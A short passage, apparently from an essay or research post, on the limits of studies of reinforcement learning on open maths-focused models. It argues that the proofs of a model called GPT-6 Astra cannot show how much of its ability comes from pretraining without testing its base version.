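Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and, apart from the artificial tasks, focused on maths. The companies with the strongest models may use far more reinforcement learning, on a wider range of tasks, and outsiders can rarely test the base versions. GPT-6 Astra's proofs of open conjectures go beyond any published answer, but we can't tell from them how much of the ability came from pretraining. To find out, a developer would have to give the base version the same problems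 and count how many attempts it needs.
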